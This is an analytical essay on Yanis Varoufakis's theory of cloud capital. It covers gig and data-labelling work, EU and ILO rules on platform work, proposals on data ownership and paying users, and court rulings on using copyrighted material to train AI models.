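Varoufakis ends the book by saying that workers are becoming cloud proles on the job and cloud serfs in their free time. By 2026 he was describing Uber journeys on which both the paid driver and the unpaid passenger add to cloud capital. Uber records where its cars go, and he argues that cloudalists use such records to improve assistants like Amazon's Alexa. He offers no evidence that Uber's records reach Amazon, but Uber can use them itself to forecast demand and journey times.

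The driver's work is hard to describe as paid or unpaid. The fare covers the driving, but nobody pays separately for the record of the route. Employers have long kept such by-products of work. Around 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor timed steelworkers with a stopwatch and used the results to speed up their work.

Varoufakis also varies his labels for such people. He calls Uber drivers cloud proles, but he writes that struggling self-employed people become cloud serfs, and in his 2026 notes he defends the idea of an Uber "cloud serf". Drivers could also be classed as very small vassal capitalists, since they supply their own cars and reach passengers only through the app.

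Data labellers are a harder case for Varoufakis, because they are paid to produce training data. They outline pedestrians in street photographs, for example, or rank a chatbot's answers from best to worst. He uses Mechanical Turk as an example of old-fashioned piecework, but its workers also labelled the pictures in ImageNet, the collection that researchers used to train the neural networks behind the AI boom of the 2010s.

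In 2026 Varoufakis accepts that cloud proles' paid work adds to cloud capital, and he names Mechanical Turk workers among them. This is another reason to doubt his claim to Equal Times that free labourers produce most cloud capital. Users' clicks are plentiful and cost the company nothing extra, but they mostly record what people chose. A company that wants someone to outline a tumour on a scan, or explain why one legal answer is better than another, generally has to pay.

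Pay for this work varies widely. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama. AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers, at many times that rate. The book's description of a cloud-based sweatshop fits the Kenyan workers but not the doctors, although both are paid to produce training data.

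### The proposed alliance

Varoufakis argues that organising paid workers will not be enough, because exploitation in his theory extends beyond the workplace. In 2023 he called for a grand coalition of traditional workers, cloud proles, cloud serfs and at least some vassal capitalists, and in 2026 he repeated the call for a "united front". As an example, he describes a one-day strike in Amazon's warehouses worldwide while users stay off the website. If Amazon lost 10 per cent of its usual revenue that day, he thinks, its share price could fall further than it would in any traditional strike. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the Progressive International, a left-wing network to which Varoufakis belongs, has already worked with the union federation UNI Global Union on annual one-day strikes by Amazon workers in many countries.

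A one-day boycott that cut Amazon's revenue for the day by a tenth would cost it less than 0.03 per cent of its annual revenue, and almost nothing if shoppers simply ordered a day later. The share price would fall only if investors took the boycott as a sign of worse to come. Varoufakis considers the small sacrifice asked of each person a strength of the plan, but it is also why Amazon could wait the boycott out.

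The allies also have conflicting interests. If a campaign cut Amazon's share of the $1,000 electric bicycle from $400 to $100, the maker, its workers and its customers would all want the $300 saved. Higher wages in Amazon's warehouses could raise the fees that sellers pay, and restaurants that sell through delivery apps benefit from low courier pay. One person can be on both sides, since a picker exhausted by the demands of fast delivery may order from Amazon when she gets home. The reviewer in Foreign Policy In Focus would also add to the alliance communities that object to data centres' use of water and electricity.

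Varoufakis admits that his proposal is contentious, and points out that revolutionaries since Marx have debated alliances between workers, peasants and small proprietors. The age of the debate doesn't settle it. But the groups do share a narrower interest. A seller suspended by Amazon, a courier locked out by an app and a user who has lost an account all want to know which rule they broke and to put their case to a human being. A coalition for rights of appeal would probably be easier to hold together than one for overthrowing technofeudalism.

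### New law on platform work

The European Union has begun to give couriers and drivers such rights. Under its Platform Work Directive of 2024, a company that controls someone's work through an app counts as the employer unless it proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly treat one in five platform workers as independent contractors. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux, where most delivery platforms class riders as self-employed. After costs, riders were left with under €4 an hour, roughly one third of the minimum wage.

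The directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. The right to information might eventually help to test what Varoufakis alleges about Uber, if national courts read it broadly enough to cover how an app calculates each offer.

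Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delay over a whistle-blower directive.

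Even governments that act may not achieve much. Early drafts of the directive listed concrete signs that a platform controls its workers, but the final text leaves the conditions to each country, as *A window of opportunity at risk* points out. A courier could therefore count as an employee in one country and as self-employed in another. In German food delivery, the problem is often subcontracting, which Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) examine in *Employees without Employers*. A rider may already have an employment contract, but with a subcontractor rather than the platform whose app directs her. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested making platforms employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree. The directive does not cover Amazon's warehouse staff, because a warehouse is not a labour platform.

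The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Delegates approved Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The convention covers pay, safety and algorithmic management, among other things, and applies to platform workers whatever their employment status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* reports that it also covers data work, so it could protect a freelance labeller who finds work through a platform. But she will benefit only if her government ratifies the convention and puts it into national law.

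## Who should own the data and the models trained on it

A data labeller has a contract and can hold out for better pay, but someone whose clicks or posts train the same system has only the terms of service she agreed to. Any claim to more would probably have to rest on ownership, and the law treats the things she might own very differently from one another.

Personal data are mostly facts about people, such as where someone was at noon. European law lets people see, move and delete data about themselves without making them the owners. Copyright protects creative works, including a holiday video on Instagram, though the person who posts it grants Meta a free worldwide licence. A trained model is a file of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Companies protect these files mainly by keeping them secret, and copyright may not cover them because no human wrote the numbers. Data centres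 and platforms are ordinary company property, so owning all the data about herself would not give a user any say in how Instagram's feed works.

### Varoufakis's remedies from 2023 to 2026

In the last chapter of his 2023 book, Varoufakis proposes a Bill of Digital Rights that would let people choose which of their data to sell and to whom. App developers would have to buy data from consenting users through a micropayment scheme called "Penny For Your Thought". Users would pay small sums for the apps, which they could afford because the central bank would pay everyone a basic income. He aims to end services that are free only because the company sells its users' attention.

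Varoufakis would also give every employee of a company one share, which nobody could sell, and one vote on everything from pay to strategy. Mark Zuckerberg would have a single vote at Meta. Varoufakis admits that this would leave cloud capital as powerful as before, so he adds panels of randomly chosen citizens, including customers, who would grade each company and could trigger an inquiry that might end in the company's deregistration. He closes the chapter by calling for collective ownership of cloud capital.

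It is not obvious who would belong to the collective. In Varoufakis's sketch of a better society, employees own companies, drivers run cooperatives and a municipality owns the local news site, but people own nothing by virtue of being users. At Meta, some 78,000 employees would hold all the votes over apps that about 3.6 billion people use every day, or one voter for every 46,000 users. This is odd for a theory in which users built most of the capital. Varoufakis also expects employees to break up companies of more than about 500 people, because voting on everything would become unwieldy. If Instagram were split into dozens of companies, they would be of little use to anyone unless posts could be exchanged between them.

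Engineers call this interoperability, and it already lets customers of rival phone companies call each other. In 2023 Varoufakis doubted that governments could force Twitter to share a user's old posts and photos with Mastodon, a non-commercial rival. By February 2026 he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) lists interoperability laws among the "small regulatory steps" to take first, before "re-thinking property rights over data and cloud capital". The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires some interoperability from the largest messaging services, and in November 2025 Meta began connecting WhatsApp in Europe to two small rivals, BirdyChat and Haiket. Moving a million followers off X would be much harder. Still, this proposal best fits the evidence on why people stay on platforms, because it would let someone leave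 and keep in touch with friends who stay.

In August 2026 Varoufakis denied that data is "the new land" from which a feudal class draws its power, and called the belief data fetishism. He argued that full property rights over data would dissolve surveillance capitalism, the writer Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model that harvests personal data to predict and shape behaviour. He reasoned that a system one Bill of Digital Rights could end was never much of a transformation. He thought cloud capital's power to steer people would survive such a bill.

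Varoufakis's views are partly consistent. He wanted collective ownership of cloud capital in 2023 and still does, and data rights were only ever one of several protections. But in his 2023 book he blames the sale of users' attention for turning them into cloud serfs, and offers a Bill of Digital Rights as part of the solution. Three years later he says a bill of the same name would leave the real problem untouched, and he has not explained the change.

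The premise is also doubtful, because owners can sign their rights away. Varoufakis asks in the book when anyone last declined the terms of a software update. If Instagram required users to license their data, most would presumably agree, and the surveillance would continue under that licence. Charging for apps, as he proposes, would let people refuse. But a company could then offer a discount to users who sold their data, and the people who needed the discount would be watched most closely.

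### Doctorow's objection to owning data

The notes to the August essay include a more basic objection from the writer Cory Doctorow. "Data is valuable but it is not property," he told Varoufakis, adding that the same is true of people. He asks who owns the fact that your father is your father, and whether a property right would let an abusive father who wanted to hide the relationship stop you from publishing it. He also asks whether your children may give half of your DNA to a genetic testing company. He would rather regulate data under headings such as privacy and labour.

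The objection works because owning something normally means being able to exclude others from it, and most interesting facts about a person are also facts about someone else. A message has a sender and a recipient, and a list of friends describes everyone on it. Joint ownership would not help much, since either every friend could veto the use of the list or any one of them could sell it. Privacy law can avoid the problem by limiting what a company does with the list, whoever supplied it.

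Varoufakis calls this a "devastating challenge" to the bourgeois idea of individual property in private data. It is just as damaging to Penny For Your Thought, in which people sell their data individually. His February call to rethink property rights over data could still hold if he meant some kind of shared control, but he didn't say.

### Paying users for their data

Economists had already proposed a scheme similar to Penny For Your Thought, but without socialism. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two co-authors, argues that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. Users therefore have no reason to supply better data, for instance by describing a photograph carefully. Paying them would improve the data and spread the gains from AI more widely. Because a few large companies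 buy most of the data, the paper also proposes that organisations like trade unions bargain for users.

Their proposal rests on a different view of value from the one Varoufakis now holds. They think users' data make the economy more productive and that a working market would reward users for this. On his 2026 account, any payment to users would have to come out of the surplus that waged workers create. If Amazon shared its cut of an electric bicycle's price with people who write reviews, the bicycle workers might reasonably ask why it didn't take a smaller cut.

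The sums would also be small. Meta made a net profit of about $60.5 billion in 2025, its latest full year, and an average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps each day that December. Dividing one by the other gives

$60.5 billion ÷ 3.58 billion ≈ $17 per person per year,

or less than five cents a day, and that is with nothing left for shareholders. An equal split hides big differences between countries. In late 2023, when Meta last published regional figures, Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about five times the world average. If profit follows the same pattern, a North American's share would be nearly $90 a year, and people in poorer countries would get much less than $17.

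Profit is an imperfect measure of what users contribute, since Meta also spends heavily on research that may raise its profits later. A user bargaining alone would probably get less than the average, because Meta would lose almost nothing if she withheld her data. Only a large group could bargain for more, which is why the 2018 proposal relies on unions.

A payment of $17 a year is too little to live on, and far less than Facebook users told Aral and colleagues they would want to give up the site for one month. But a tenth of Meta's profit would be $6 billion, enough to pay for a lot of public research or local journalism. This is a reason to prefer collective remedies, such as a tax, to individual payments, whether or not users are serfs.

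### What goes into an AI model

Varoufakis's description of billions of people working for free is fairly accurate for the systems that choose what appears in a feed. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude draw on a wider range of training data.

| Input | Who supplies it | What they usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who has written on a public site | Nothing |
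| Books | Authors and publishers | The price of a copy, or nothing if the copy was pirated |
| Licensed material | Newspapers, picture libraries, online forums | A fee, paid to the company that holds the rights |
| User conversations | People who use chatbots | The use of the chatbot |
| Paid annotation | Data labellers and hired experts | Wages or piece rates |
| Synthetic data and self-play | Other models and simulators | No payment, though the computing is expensive |

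Most of the web text is unpaid work, as Varoufakis would expect. But many of the people who wrote it never used the AI company's products. A blogger whose 2009 posts helped train ChatGPT was not OpenAI's cloud serf when she wrote them. Companies have turned her work into an asset without having to lock her into their products.

Reddit's licensing of its users' posts may be the best example for Varoufakis's theory. Users of the discussion site write nearly everything on it for free. In early 2024 Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train AI on those posts. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so the deal was worth about 82 cents a year per daily user. None of that money went to the people who wrote the posts.

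By the end of 2025, the main chatbot developers had similar terms for using people's conversations. OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, unless the user switched this off. Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it asked users to choose, with permission switched on by default. It would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed, and for 30 days if the user refused. Google used chats with its Gemini assistant to improve its services unless people changed a setting, and human reviewers read some of those chats. Meta trained on conversations with its assistant and on adults' public posts, though Europeans could object.

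Business customers got better terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised not to train on these customers' data by default. Companies with lawyers and large budgets evidently think keeping their data out of training is worth insisting on.

Conversations with ChatGPT do not fit neatly into Varoufakis's categories. He counts the machinery behind a paid subscription as productive capital, so people whose chats improve ChatGPT are helping to build productive capital without pay. Yet he presents this kind of unpaid work as unique to cloud capital. He does expect AI companies to move from selling subscriptions to steering users, through assistants that remember everything a person has said. Such an assistant can look up a stored record of a user's chats when she asks a question, without training on them, and she would find it just as hard to leave.

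Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, raises a different doubt in a comment that Varoufakis prints in his notes. Assange considers Facebook posts and searches a "low volume and noisy" source of training data, and expects sensors, simulation and machines' own questioning to matter more. He gives the example of chess, where he says computers learned from human games for 40 years, until a program started from a blank slate, played against itself and surpassed all human chess within 24 hours. He means AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero did learn without any human games, but the history is a little off, since the best earlier programs relied mostly on fast search and rules that people had written.

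Self-play works in chess because the program can use the rules to determine who has won. A similar method works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that had learned to reason mostly by trial and error on such problems, though it started from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. A program has no comparable way to check whether a particular woman will enjoy a cycling video. Assange's point therefore weakens the unpaid-user account for a model that proves theorems, but barely weakens it for a feed that must predict people's tastes.

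### What the courts have decided

In the United States, most disputes over training are about fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Rights holders had claimed 91 per cent of the books by the time another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the case's official website, the first payments were due in the week of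 23 November and would cover about 70 per cent of each award.

The settlement money compensates for piracy. Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, so on his reasoning a company that paid for one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more. The settlement covers only copyright holders of listed books, so people who have written at length on Reddit get nothing for their posts. The list also leaves out books that nobody had registered in time with the US Copyright Office.

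A second ruling that month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also favored the developer, but on narrow grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the authors offered too little evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books, and suggested that better evidence could win in many other cases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge.

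Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first American appeal ruling on the question went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had used headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that copyright protected the headnotes and that the copying was unfair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

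She called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court also stressed that it was not ruling on generative AI, but lawyers expect others to try its reasoning in those cases soon. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to a phrase when there are very few ways to express the idea. In early November 2026, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* still described the law as unsettled.

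Thomson Reuters's editors wrote the headnotes, following detailed guidelines, and the company holds the copyright. So even the strongest victory against an AI developer went to an employer rather than the writers. Ordinary users are in a worse position. Clicks, ratings and locations are largely facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Copyright can protect a post, but its author has already licensed it to the platform. Americans also generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and hardly anyone registers a Reddit comment.

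Users have instead had to rely on privacy law, which mostly lets them refuse the use of their data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne declined to stop Meta from training on Europeans' public posts, partly because people could object or make their posts private.

### Owning the model

Even if users owned all their data, the developer would still have the trained model. In *Theorising Digital Dispossession*, the sociologist Aishik Saha makes a Marxist case for going further. He rejects the comparison of data to a raw material like oil because it hides the work that produced the data. He describes recommender systems as "congealed alienated labour", meaning users' past activity stored in a machine that somebody else owns. If he is right, users have a claim to the system itself, which Varoufakis's 2026 theory does not give them. But engineers and chip makers also put work into the system, and Saha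 does not provide a way to calculate anyone's share.

Regulators have occasionally responded to the misuse of data by acting against the models trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The users got no stake in the models.

Courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator's parameters were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. If the Munich view prevails, songwriters may gain some control over models that have memorised their lyrics, but people whose clicks slightly adjusted a model's parameters will not.

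Another approach is to let everyone have the model. DeepSeek already lets anyone download its models, although running the largest ones takes expensive chips. Open release is a real alternative to secrecy for a model that writes code. It would do much less to weaken Meta's hold on people, because a town with a copy of Instagram's recommender still wouldn't have Instagram's users.

This supports Varoufakis's view that data is not the main source of the cloudalists' power, and it is the best argument for his plan to put platforms themselves under collective ownership. But the plan is risky by his own theory, because if the machines are as good at changing people's behaviour as he believes, a public owner would acquire that ability too. He would put residents chosen partly by lottery in charge of local news algorithms and ban advertising from them. The ban would remove one motive for manipulation,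 but an official who wanted to win a referendum would still have a motive.
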